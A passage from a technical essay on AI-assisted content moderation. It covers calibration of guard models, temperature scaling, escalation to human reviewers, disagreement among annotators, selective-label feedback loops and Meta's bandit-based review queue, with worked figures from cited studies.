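Suppose a model makes 80% of its decisions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of those right. It makes the other 20% with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration in nine models built to filter chatbot conversations. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for chatbots' answers, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent very few of those models' verdicts to people, however often they were wrong.

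The standard repair is temperature scaling. It first converts the score *p* into log-odds, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are zero at a score of 0.5 and grow without limit as the score approaches 1. It then divides by a fixed number *T*, the temperature, and converts back:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

Engineers choose the *T* that makes the new scores best fit a set of labelled posts. If *T* is above 1, every score moves towards 50%. With a temperature of 6.2, 99% confidence becomes 68% and 90% becomes 59%.

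Temperature scaling does not change the order of the cases. It divides every logit *z* by the same positive number, so the larger of two values stays larger, and the post with the probability closest to 0.5 before scaling is still the closest afterwards. Each post's probability also stays on the same side of 0.5, so no verdict changes in a two-way decision such as remove or keep.

The correction's effect on what reviewers see therefore depends on how the platform escalates cases. Reviewers receive exactly the same posts as before if the platform sends them the least certain 20%, but they may receive far more if it uses fixed thresholds. At a temperature of 6.2, a post needs an original score of about 0.99999999 to stay above 0.95, so a platform that kept its old upper threshold of 0.95 would remove almost nothing automatically.

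Using one temperature for all posts can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. It is right on 837 of the 900 posts in a major language (93%), but on only 63 of the 100 posts in a smaller language. The cost rule would treat all 1,000 alike, although the posts in the smaller language need review much more.

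*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Meta that looks for such groups automatically and corrects the scores within each. The corrections differ between groups, so they can change which cases rank as least certain, and they often improve the ranking. In live tests, the method beat a simpler correction similar to temperature scaling on 24 of 27 Meta models. Meta uses it on hundreds of models, though the paper doesn't report how many moderate content.

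### What happens when the model keeps only its surest cases

How much a platform gains from escalation depends on the order in which it escalates cases, and a well-calibrated model can still order them badly. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration and ordering separately, along with the direction of each model's errors. The test has about 1,400 items from seven public collections, half harmful and half harmless, including insults aimed at groups, prompts to chatbots and descriptions of immoral acts. Hu ranked five general-purpose models, all small, freely downloadable and well behind the strongest models of 2026.

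The last three columns of the table show the selective risk when the model decides everything, its surest 80% and its surest half.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Risk at 100% | Risk at 80% | Risk at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.137 | 0.084 |
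| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.120 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.322 | 0.290 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.464 | 0.433 | 0.332 |

Llama flagged most of the harmless items, including a person's sentence about how coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo made the opposite error and missed more than half of the harmful items. One of these said that disabled children should be kept out of public schools, but contained no slurs or swear words.

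These tendencies depend partly on how the question is put. The models had to answer A to flag an item and B to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters for four of the models on three of the collections, the direction of error reversed in four of the twelve combinations. On the descriptions of immoral acts, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items to missing 2%, and from flagging 3% of the harmless ones to flagging 73%. A platform that tuned its thresholds under one prompt would have to retune them after a change this small.

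All the general-purpose models were overconfident. The best-fitting temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and temperature scaling cut the calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Scaling would not change the risk figures in the table, because those depend only on the order of the cases.

OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models, but it was still wrong on nearly one in four of the items in its most confident half. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on its most confident half. A platform that chose its model by calibration error would have picked OLMo and paid people to review half of the content for a fairly small improvement in accuracy on the rest.

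Half of Hu's items were harmful, so the absolute figures do not carry over to a platform where perhaps 0.4% of posts break a rule. The choice of model can also change. Hu calculated that if both kinds of error are weighted equally and harmful content makes up 5% or less of the total, OLMo performs best because it flags the fewest harmless items. But OLMo misses half of the harmful content, which shows that equal weights make little sense when violations are rare.

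Newer models can be considerably better at identifying their own mistakes, but not reliably. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice and a confidence value instead of written text. On 3,689 posts from Bluesky, with similar past decisions supplied as examples, Jev was right 86.7% of the time. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 71.9% of the posts, and it was right on 94.3% of those. It was right on only about two-thirds of the remaining posts, which would go to people, so the selection worked well.

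On a harder task, in which Jev had to identify the exact rule a Reddit comment broke or classify it as breaking none, the same cut-off covered 41% of comments with an accuracy of only 67.6%. Laya was less accurate on the Bluesky posts about which it was most confident (63.4%) than on all the Bluesky posts (66.0%). A platform that copied the 0.8 cut-off from one model or task to another could automate the wrong cases.

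A model's confidence is also a weak guide to whether people would agree on a post. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was only modestly better than chance at identifying the posts that human annotators disagreed on most.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

If one confidence value is unreliable, a second model can learn to combine several. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, most of them at the company Zefr, trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a language model's verdict was wrong. It used three kinds of signal:

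- the probabilities behind the verdict, such as how far the chosen answer was ahead of the next one
- the confidence that the language model stated when asked
- whether it declined to give a verdict, and for which reason

The researchers also tried asking the language models to reason step by step before answering. This made the models more confident without making their confidence more accurate, so the reported results don't include it.

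One test used 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other used 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, in categories such as drugs and military conflict. The final tests contained about 900 verdicts on the texts, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 on the videos, 45 of them wrong. Depending on the language model, the trained selector sent 16% to 26% of the text cases and 5% to 27% of the video cases to a person.

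The selector escalated 148 text cases for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, while a simple rule based on the gap between the two most probable answers escalated 331. Results on the videos were more mixed, and for three of the nine language models the selector did no better on cost than the simple rule.

The third signal separates two reasons for doubt. The language model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Evidence is inconclusive when, for example, a video has no transcript or the image is ambiguous, and Bachar and colleagues would send such a case to a senior reviewer. The definition is inconclusive when the rule does not cover the case. Those cases should go to the people who write the rules, because reviewers may decide similar cases differently, and the conflicting decisions will end up in the training data.

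The language models gave these answers in fewer than 5% of cases. The selector's results were worse without them, most clearly for two of Google's Gemini models, which shows that the answers help predict mistakes. The tests did not check whether the models were right when they attributed a case to a gap in the rules, and a platform would need to know that before sending such cases to its policy team.

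### Checking the reported savings

Bachar and colleagues report large savings from better escalation. For gpt-4o-mini on the texts, they report a cost of $127 for always trusting the model and $38 with their selector. The $38 cannot be the total cost. If 150 mistakes cost $127, each costs about 85 cents. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of that, or 54 cents. Even with a perfect selector, which escalated only the 150 wrong verdicts, reviews would have cost $81.

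The discrepancy comes from the cost formula, which in the notation used above is:

cost = *L* × (mistakes let through) + (*c* − *L*) × (mistakes caught) + *c* × (correct verdicts escalated)

When a review catches a mistake, that mistake drops out of the first term, which already saves *L*. The second term then subtracts *L* again, so the formula credits every caught mistake twice. The actual total is simpler:

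total cost = *L* × (mistakes let through) + *c* × (all reviews)

A recalculation from the published figures puts the saving compared with always trusting the model at between about $4 and $9, whereas the table suggests $89. With 148 reviews, a reported cost of $38 implies that the selector caught about 100 mistakes and let 50 through. The missed mistakes cost $42 and the reviews $80, for a total of about $122. The paper's accuracy scores imply a slightly better result, with 105 mistakes caught and a total of $118.

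These corrected totals are not in the paper, and they are approximate because the paper's figures do not fully agree with each other. For example, in its table of results for different review costs, the total for gpt-4o-mini falls and then rises as reviews become more expensive, when it could only rise with the same cases escalated each time.

The trained selector still did its main job well, catching nearly as many mistakes as the simple rule with fewer than half the reviews. The simple rule's 331 reviews alone cost $179, which brings its total under the same correction to more than $200, so the platform would have been better off with no reviewers.

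The saving is small mainly because reviews are expensive in this example. A review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake, so it pays for itself only if the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. Roughly 70% of the 148 escalated verdicts were wrong, just above that break-even point. The original formula counts each caught mistake twice, which lowers the apparent break-even point to 32%, so a platform that used it to tune its threshold would send people too many cases. If a review cost only a twentieth as much as a mistake, as in the example with 10 cents and $2, the same 148 reviews would cut the total cost by about 60%.

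The calculation also assumes, as the paper does, that reviewers are always right. If they were wrong about 8% of the escalated cases, as on the platform with a million posts a day, they would make about 12 mistakes. Those mistakes would cost another $10, which is more than the saving.

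## Disputed cases and confident mistakes

A platform that escalates by confidence sends people the posts its model classifies with low confidence. These may not be disputed cases, which are those where competent moderators applying the same rules disagree. A model can have low confidence about a post that any moderator would settle in seconds, and very high confidence about one that moderators disagree on.

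### Four combinations

| | Most people agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model is sure | "Claim your free phone here", posted 5,000 times with the same link | "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" |
| Model is unsure | "I'm going to murder you tonight", sent to a chess partner | "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built" |

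The examples on the left are invented, and those on the right come from research. The system removes the spam by itself and is almost always right. The chess message goes to a reviewer, who sees the joke at once, so the platform loses only the reviewer's time. The comment about "these people" should also go to a person, and it does, because the text doesn't reveal who they are. Wawer and Chudziak report that human raters disagreed strongly about it, and so did copies of a language model given different instructions.

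*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) reports that a commercial model gave the comment about the brain a 96% probability of being toxic, while 59% of human raters called it toxic. A system that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.95 would remove it, and no moderator would see it unless the writer appealed. The removal might be right, but the danger is that the platform would record it as an easy case even though raters were divided. The same model also gave 96% to a sarcastic comment that only 30% of raters found toxic, which is a confident mistake by the majority's standard.

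The model is of the same type as the two that Mazzoni and Failla tested. Yadav ran it on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. Yadav took the quarter of comments that divided raters most and measured how often the model was less confident about one of these than about one of the others. It was less confident 46% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On a sample of ordinary traffic, when the model reported a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, an average of only 49% of raters agreed. That average may combine comments that every rater called toxic with comments that none did, but the 97% was far too high either way.

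Other models do better. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the commercial model scored 56% on the same measure and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored 75%. Perspective had an advantage because it had trained on comments from this collection, but its result suggests that a model's confidence can reflect how much people disagree, depending on what the model learns from.

### How a majority vote erases disagreement

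Suppose five moderators judge each of 1,000 similar posts, and each time three vote to remove the post and two vote to keep it. A model learns the share of removals in its training data, so one trained on the majority decisions scores these posts close to 1, while one trained on all 5,000 votes scores them 0.6. If the system removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.95 to people, it would remove all 1,000 posts automatically with the first model and send them all to people with the second.

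Training on a single decision per post distorts the model's scores less than training on a majority vote. If each post went to one moderator chosen at random, about 600 would be marked for removal, and the model would again learn a score of 0.6. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, that one vote per comment worked as well as five for adjusting a trained model's scores to match how people's votes divided. A platform that collects five votes and keeps only the majority pays more than one that collects a single vote, and its data is a poorer record of how moderators divide.

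A score of 0.6 can mean that moderators are divided, with two in five objecting to each removal. It can also mean that the network can't distinguish between posts that moderators would agree on, for example if 600 of 1,000 posts with that score were obvious threats and 400 were obvious jokes. A better model or more context would remove the doubt in the second case, but if moderators are divided, a better model would still give 0.6. To tell these cases apart, a platform needs several independent judgments of the same post, which a log of single decisions doesn't contain.

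In the data that Bisharat and colleagues used, five annotators graded each of a large set of Instagram comments as not bullying, mild, moderate or severe. Of the 9,553 bullying comments with a clear leading grade, only 4.1% got the same grade from all five. About three-quarters were contested, meaning that no more than three annotators agreed on a grade. The model's error rate on these was 1.9 times its rate on the others, partly because a narrow majority could easily have gone the other way with different annotators. Yet the model's uncertainty hardly distinguished contested comments from the others, scoring 54% where guessing would score 50%, and calibration didn't change this.

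### Disputes among Reddit's moderators

Paid annotators may disagree about things that working moderators would settle easily. Alipour and colleagues studied Reddit logs, which record what moderators do in practice. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on the same post or comment. Such cases accounted for 13.5% of the logged actions.

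It is unclear how many of these were disagreements between people. Cases with no bot involved made up 54% of the disputed actions, yet 87% of the disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. For both figures to be right, disputes between people would have to average more than 25 actions each, which seems unlikely. Bots clearly caused a large share of the disputes, almost always by removing too much. One filter removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", which the filter blocked to enforce a ban on transgender topics. A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting a crude tool, and no competent colleague would object.

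Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment, suicide and brigading (when users of one community join another's discussions en masse to sway them) were also more common among disputed cases. Judging all of these depends on context or on what the writer intended. Rules about format, such as a minimum comment length, rarely led to disputes.

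A log probably understates disagreement, because it records a dispute only if a second moderator looks at the case and acts. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which moderators of a popular subreddit disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models 24,000 cases, along with each community's name, description and rules. They averaged each model's F1 scores for removals and approvals, a measure on which guessing scores about 0.5. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on disputes that involved a bot, and about 0.51 on disputes between people, which is hardly better than guessing.

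The test was bound to be hard on the models because it treated the last action as correct, so a model that agreed with the overruled moderator was marked wrong. The models also saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which matters a great deal for identifying trolling. The researchers suggest that better models may not solve the problem. Their results support this for models that see only the comment and the rules, but a moderator can also read the thread. The models they tested, which included GPT-5 Mini, are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

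### Whether hesitation reveals a hard case

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning is another possible sign of doubt. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compared it with the time people take. For each of 15 pairs of artificial posts, 1,854 people chose the post more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

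Davidson set the difficulty of each pair in advance, based on the language of the posts. A pair was easy if one post contained a racist slur and the other did not, and hard if both were equally offensive. People took 31% longer on hard pairs than on other pairs, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more reasoning.

People's response times and the length of the models' reasoning were closely related when averaged over each combination of slurs, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. For single decisions the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.19, so one measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. This is partly because individual response times are noisy, since people read at different speeds and get distracted.

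The result supports using long reasoning to identify hard kinds of post. A platform might discover, for example, that its model reasons at length about reclaimed slurs, and send that whole category to people. There is weaker evidence that long reasoning can identify individual hard posts. The models chose the same post as the human participant in 75% to 95% of the pairs they reasoned about least, but in only 51% to 63% of those they reasoned about most. Only one person judged each pair, so the experiment can't show whether people would have disagreed with each other.

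Ranking two posts is also a different task from moderating one. If both contain the same racist slur, both clearly break the rule, even if it is hard to say which is worse. If a model took a long time to rank them, that would not be a reason to send either post to a reviewer.

### How disagreement lowers measured accuracy

By 2021, the best published model on a well-known toxicity test ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 95% of the time. Gordon and colleagues pointed out that this score was based on treating the majority's view as the truth, and instead compared the model's outputs with the views of individual annotators.

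Some dissenting votes are slips, which the researchers didn't want to count. Some annotators had rated the same comment more than once, so the researchers could estimate how often people contradict themselves. Suppose six annotators call a comment toxic and four don't. After the correction, 54% of the votes are stable judgments that it is toxic and 28% are stable judgments that it isn't. They discard the other 18%. A conventional test would score a model that calls the comment toxic as fully correct, but the model agrees with about two-thirds of the remaining votes (54 of 82).

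Measuring this way lowered the score from 95% to 73%. Even a model that matched every majority verdict would have a precision of 77% and a recall of 49%. The recall is low because about half of the stable "toxic" judgments came from people who had been outvoted. A perfect model of majority opinion would agree with 63% of individual judgments about misinformation and 80% of those about adult content, compared with 91% for recognising objects in photographs.

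These figures measure how many people would object to a decision, not how often such decisions break the platform's rules. The labels came from crowd workers, and trained moderators with detailed rules may well disagree less. But the criticism of majority labels has held up. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift towards measures that compare predictions with the full spread of votes or with each annotator's vote. In the Instagram study by Bisharat and colleagues, two versions of a model had nearly the same F1 against the majority grades (0.685 and 0.696), but the version trained on all the votes had about half the other's error in predicting how the votes would divide.

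### Looking for disputes directly

If a moderation system's confidence doesn't reveal disputes, a platform can train a model to predict them. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for Reddit that identifies the cases moderators are likely to disagree about and sends them to a panel. Each panel review takes several decisions instead of one, so moderators have to judge whether greater consistency is worth the extra work.

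Predicting the overall spread of votes is easier than predicting which posts will cause a dispute. Bisharat and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone achieved half of the possible improvement in predicting the spread, and that further calibration and retraining raised this to 70%. But even the retrained model's confidence had little connection with how much people disagreed about a particular comment. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models that predict each annotator separately do worse on the annotators who disagree most with the others, whose votes create disputes.

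Yadav tried a cheaper method, which asks the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment is a threat, an insult or obscene. It flags a comment as probably disputed if the model has low confidence in several answers. This raised the detection score on Civil Comments from 46% to 75%. But the questions matched that collection's categories, and the score fell to 52% on comments from a hate-speech collection. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targets a person, also scored about 52% on Civil Comments. A platform would have to find questions that suit its own disputes and check them against repeated human judgments.

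Another approach is to compare several models, or several copies of one model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that divided people. Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of a single model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared their verdicts and reasons. This method scored 72% at identifying the posts that divided people most, compared with 61% for a single copy's stated confidence. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions. Running one model repeatedly mostly shows how consistent it is with itself. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that confidence scores followed a model's own repeated answers more closely than they followed human labels.

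The five copies split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 test posts, far too many to escalate. Wawer and Chudziak put most weight on the 127 where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts, and human disagreement was highest there. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.59 on the 41 posts where the copies agreed for similar reasons, which look safest to automate, but only 0.34 on posts where they agreed for different reasons. With only 41 posts the 0.59 estimate is rough, but copies of one model could easily make the same mistakes. A larger model may not help either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that when models chose labels that no human annotator had chosen, the larger ones were more confident.

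### Escalating by stakes

Even a perfect detector of disputes might save a platform nothing. In one of Yadav's examples, a missed violation costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. If half of all people consider a post toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1, the same as a review, so a review saves nothing. If one person in six considers it toxic, keeping or removing it has an expected cost of 5/6, so a review saves 0.33. With these costs, reviewers should look first at posts that most people would leave up. Yadav's best measure of disagreement was no better than chance at reducing this kind of cost. Bisharat and colleagues found that when people reviewed 30% of comments, choosing those comments with perfect knowledge of who disagreed about what left no fewer errors than choosing them by the model's own confidence.

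Sending disputed posts to people therefore needs a justification other than average cost. One is that somebody should be answerable for a contested decision about what others may say. Another is that disputes often expose gaps in the rules, which a confident model would fill without anyone noticing.

A platform can also escalate some cases however confident the model is. It might send reviewers every proposed removal that involves suicide or a reclaimed slur, every account closure and every post likely to reach a large audience. Davidson's results favour selection by topic, since hard kinds of post were much easier to identify than hard individual posts. The rule has to be narrow, though, because on the earlier example's platform, with a million posts a day, a rule that covered 2% of posts could add as many as 20,000 daily reviews to the existing 50,000.

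Such rules can also miss mistakes. A rule based on topic depends on the model recognising the topic, and a model that mistakes a reclaimed slur for ordinary abuse may also put the post in the wrong category. A rule based on views does little for a small community whose jokes reach 40 people. It can also miss posts that the system removes before anyone has seen them, unless the platform uses predicted views.

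### Whose disagreement counts

Whether a post is disputed depends on whom the platform asks. Contractors are usually the easiest to ask, but experts know more, though this may hardly matter in clear cases. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had an expert judge 120 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The expert agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd workers were unanimous.

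People who have been targets of abuse may see it differently from both groups. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments, and it linked people's judgments to their own experience of harassment. Averages can hide such differences. Bisharat and colleagues also analysed a collection of texts labelled for irony. Men and women called almost the same share ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. A model trained on everyone's votes matched both groups better than one trained on majority labels, but still matched women's judgments less well than men's. It gives each text a single prediction, so it cannot represent two groups that read the text differently.

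Jury learning, a method described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lets designers choose whose judgments a model follows. This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to make it, and the training data must record who gave each label.

Supporters of uniform rules argue that people can predict what they may post, and that the same post gets the same treatment everywhere. Uniform rules can also protect minorities, because a community that dislikes some of its members might vote to allow abuse of them. Defenders of local judgment reply that the same words have different effects in different communities. Alipour and colleagues found that moderators of political subreddits rarely objected when filters removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when commenters were describing themselves. In a gaming subreddit, most removals in one broad category led to disputes.

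Local judgment is most valuable for deciding what a post means, where outsiders' votes mostly add errors, as in the earlier example of posts in a dialect. The case for uniformity is stronger for the rule itself, such as whether to allow abuse. A platform could therefore apply one rule everywhere and let people who know the community interpret the words. This works less well when the community is divided, for example when some members use a reclaimed slur with pride and others are hurt by it. The platform then has to decide which side prevails, and a more representative panel can only show how large each side is.

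## When the system learns only from cases people see

A reviewer's decision settles one post and also trains the next version of the model. Since the current model determines which posts reviewers see, it determines most of its own future training examples. Reviewers label the posts it classified with low confidence and hardly any of those it classified with high confidence, including the ones it got wrong.

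### Selective labels

A record has selective labels when it contains answers only for the cases somebody chose to look into. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but a defendant in jail can't skip trial, so the record shows outcomes only for people a judge released. Lenders have the same problem, according to *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), because an applicant who is denied a loan can neither repay it nor default.

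Doctors have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. If only patients with a suspicious first test get the definitive one, the hospital never learns how many sick people the first test missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the gap affects evaluation as well as training. A platform that tests its model only on reviewed posts will likewise miss every mistake the model made on posts no reviewer saw.

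The usual way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. If reviewers see one in 50 posts of some kind, each one they see can count 50 times. This doesn't work for kinds of post they never see, because there are no examples to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions.

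Checking decisions is easier in moderation than in bail, because a platform can have a person review any post, while nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. User reports and appeals also bring some decisions the system made confidently back to a person, but they do so unevenly. People who share coded abuse among themselves have no reason to report it, and when a user gives up without appealing, no correction is added to the log.

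### A coded phrase that scores 0.05

Suppose the earlier platform, with a million posts a day, sends people the posts that score between 0.2 and 0.8. Some users start to use an innocent phrase as a code for abuse, and it soon appears in 10,000 posts a week. The model scores each of these posts 0.05 because it learned from 200 older posts with the phrase, of which moderators had removed 10.

No post with the phrase reaches a reviewer. If 70% of the new posts are abusive, the system misses 7,000 violations a week. Retraining doesn't help, because the log still holds the same 200 labelled posts.

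Now suppose the platform also reviews 1% of all posts at random. Reviewers label about 100 posts with the phrase each week and remove about 70 of them. At the next retraining, the log has 300 labelled posts with the phrase and 80 removals, so the score rises to 80/300, or 0.27, which is inside the review band. Every post with the phrase now goes to a person, so reviewers label 10,000 of them the following week instead of 100.

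Reviewing posts in order to learn from them is called exploration. Reviewing 1% of this platform's traffic would add 10,000 reviews a day to the 50,000 it already does, and most of them would find nothing wrong, though they can also be used to measure the system's errors. Reviewing 0.1% would take a tenth as many reviews but yield only ten labels a week for posts with the phrase. At that rate the score takes six weeks to reach 0.2, and the platform misses about 42,000 violations in the meantime, compared with 7,000 at 1%.

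### When the model's own decisions become labels

The example assumed that the model trains only on decisions people made. Suppose the platform instead trains the model on the current status of every post, so that a post nobody reviewed counts as allowed. In the first week, the log then gains 9,900 "allowed" posts with the phrase, alongside the 100 that people judged. The score becomes 80/10,200, or less than 0.01. The model now rates the phrase as more likely to be harmless than it did before, even though reviewers removed 70% of the posts they saw.

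Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that are repeatedly retrained on a mixture of human answers and their own. They illustrate the danger with photographs of women in healthcare, in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and look no different from them. A classifier that always gives the likelier answer labels every new photograph "nurse", so the next training set contains a larger share of nurses than the last. A model that assigned "nurse" to a random two-thirds of the photographs would leave the share unchanged.

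They also prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow:

total growth in bias ≤ ((m + k) / m) × δ

Here m is the number of new human labels in each round, k is the number of new labels from the model, and δ is the most by which the bias in the model's answers can exceed the bias in its training data. With 50,000 human labels and 950,000 from the model, the factor is 20. A δ of one percentage point could therefore grow to at most 20 points, however many rounds follow, because the new human labels in each round counteract the bias.

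The proof assumes that the human labels come from a random sample of all cases, but escalation does not select cases at random. For posts with the coded phrase, m is zero and the formula sets no limit. With 1% random review, the factor is 100, so the limit is too loose to be useful unless δ is very small.

In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the loop's effect depended on the task. Bias stayed stable when models sorted a skewed collection of small images into categories, but gender bias grew considerably when models identified people's roles in pictures. Text generators became more toxic and repetitive, though much less so when they chose words at random in proportion to each word's probability. Retraining could also improve accuracy while making bias worse, so a platform that tracked only overall accuracy might conclude that the loop was helping.

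A platform could imitate the random answers by storing the model's score for an unreviewed post instead of its decision. Each of the 9,900 posts would then count as 5% of a removal, and the new score for the phrase would be (80 + 495)/10,200, or about 0.06. This stops the model from becoming more certain without evidence. But it still learns very little from the new human labels, because its old guesses outnumber them by 99 to 1.

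Training on a model's own labels can work. *ADAPT* (2025) tested this on malicious software, which also changes to avoid detection. Detectors labelled new programs and were retrained on those labels. Their F1 scores improved, in most cases mainly because they missed fewer malicious programs, even though many of the automatic labels were wrong. Perhaps a new variant usually shares enough with older ones for a confident label to be right, and training on that label then helps the detector learn the variant's new features. This might also work for an old insult in a new spelling, if the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. It would not work for the coded phrase, because the model's confident label for it is wrong. It seems safest to keep the model's own decisions out of the training labels unless a random sample has shown that decisions of that kind are reliable.

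### The bonus for uncertainty in Meta's queue

Avadhanula and colleagues describe the layer that reweights the scores of Meta's risk models every five minutes. It is a bandit algorithm, so it has exploration built in. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to spend some money on machines that look worse, in case they aren't. At Meta, each play is a review, and the reward is the severity of the violation it finds.

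The system first collects the post's scores from all the risk models. It multiplies each one by the weight for that model and score band, adds a bonus if people have reviewed few posts in the band, and takes the highest result as the post's predicted severity. When the posts in a band have similar scores, the bonus is roughly:

bonus = σ × √(ln(1/a) / n)

Here n is the number of reviewed posts in the band, σ measures how widely their severity varies around the prediction, and a is the small chance that the prediction is too low even with the bonus added. With σ = 1 and a = 0.05, the bonus falls from 0.55 after 10 reviews to 0.05 after 1,000. A post with a predicted severity of 0.24 from a model with 10 reviews would therefore rank above one with 0.64 from a model with 1,000, because their totals with the bonus are 0.79 and 0.69.

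The system uses a post's severity to estimate how much harm removing it would prevent. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks the post whose estimate is changing fastest, because delay matters most there. A post that is going viral this hour goes ahead of one that will get the same number of views over a week.

Old decisions lose weight every hour and drop out after a fixed period. Avadhanula and colleagues give two reasons for this: users learn to evade detection, and Meta regularly changes its rules. Discounting also restarts exploration. If reviewers stop seeing posts from one band and the weight of its old reviews decays to a sixteenth, its exploration bonus becomes four times as large, other things being equal. The system will then send posts from that band to reviewers again, which can reveal that an abusive trend has returned.

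Meta tested the system from 9 to 20 August 2021 in markets that included Indonesia, Turkey and North America. Reviewers handled 1,184,526 jobs in the old order and 963,908 in the new one. The company dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets partway through because of world events. The 13% gain in the value of reviewed content was probably real, but its confidence interval ranged from a trivial gain to one about twice as large.

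The test can't show how much of the gain came from exploration, because the new system also differed from the old one in other ways. The old system ordered posts using one general model, while the new one combined many specialised models and adjusted their weights within minutes. The company also measured success by its own estimate of the harm prevented among the posts people reviewed, which leaves out violations that nobody reviewed.

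A more serious limit is that the system ranks only posts that some risk model has already flagged. The bonus makes people check models whose reliability is in doubt, but not posts that every model passes, so they would still miss the coded phrase. With the racist emojis of 2021, somebody had to notice the abuse and write a model for it before the bonus could have any effect.

*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers some separate evidence for exploration itself. It simulated a stream of posts from a hate-speech collection of about 135,000. The system could publish or block each post. Publishing earned 1 point if the post was harmless and lost half a point if it was hateful, while blocking always earned half a point. Publishing therefore has the higher expected score only if the post has more than a two-thirds chance of being harmless. The system learns nothing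 from blocking a post, so if it always takes the option that looks better, it may start blocking a harmless kind of post after a few bad examples and never discover the mistake.

Li and colleagues' method adds random variation to its estimates, more where it has little data, so it explores by publishing some posts it would otherwise block. It was more accurate over time than the system without exploration, and did 5% better than an earlier method that also explored. However, it had to publish hate speech to learn, which a platform can avoid by asking a reviewer to judge the posts instead.

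### A separate queue for posts that teach

An uncertainty bonus can still leave a whole kind of content without labels. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proves this in a mathematical model of a platform where reviewers are scarce and posts wait in a queue.

Posts in their model belong to types, such as texts that contain a certain word. Some posts of a type are harmful and others harmless, and the system can't tell which without a review. For each type, r is the average loss per period if the system decides without help, using the better of its two options, to keep every post of the type or to remove them all. If 40% of a type are harmful and each wrong decision costs one unit per period, keeping everything loses 0.4 and removing everything loses 0.6, so r = 0.4. A post that people would view for ℓ periods has an expected loss of r × ℓ. It joins the review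 queue if:

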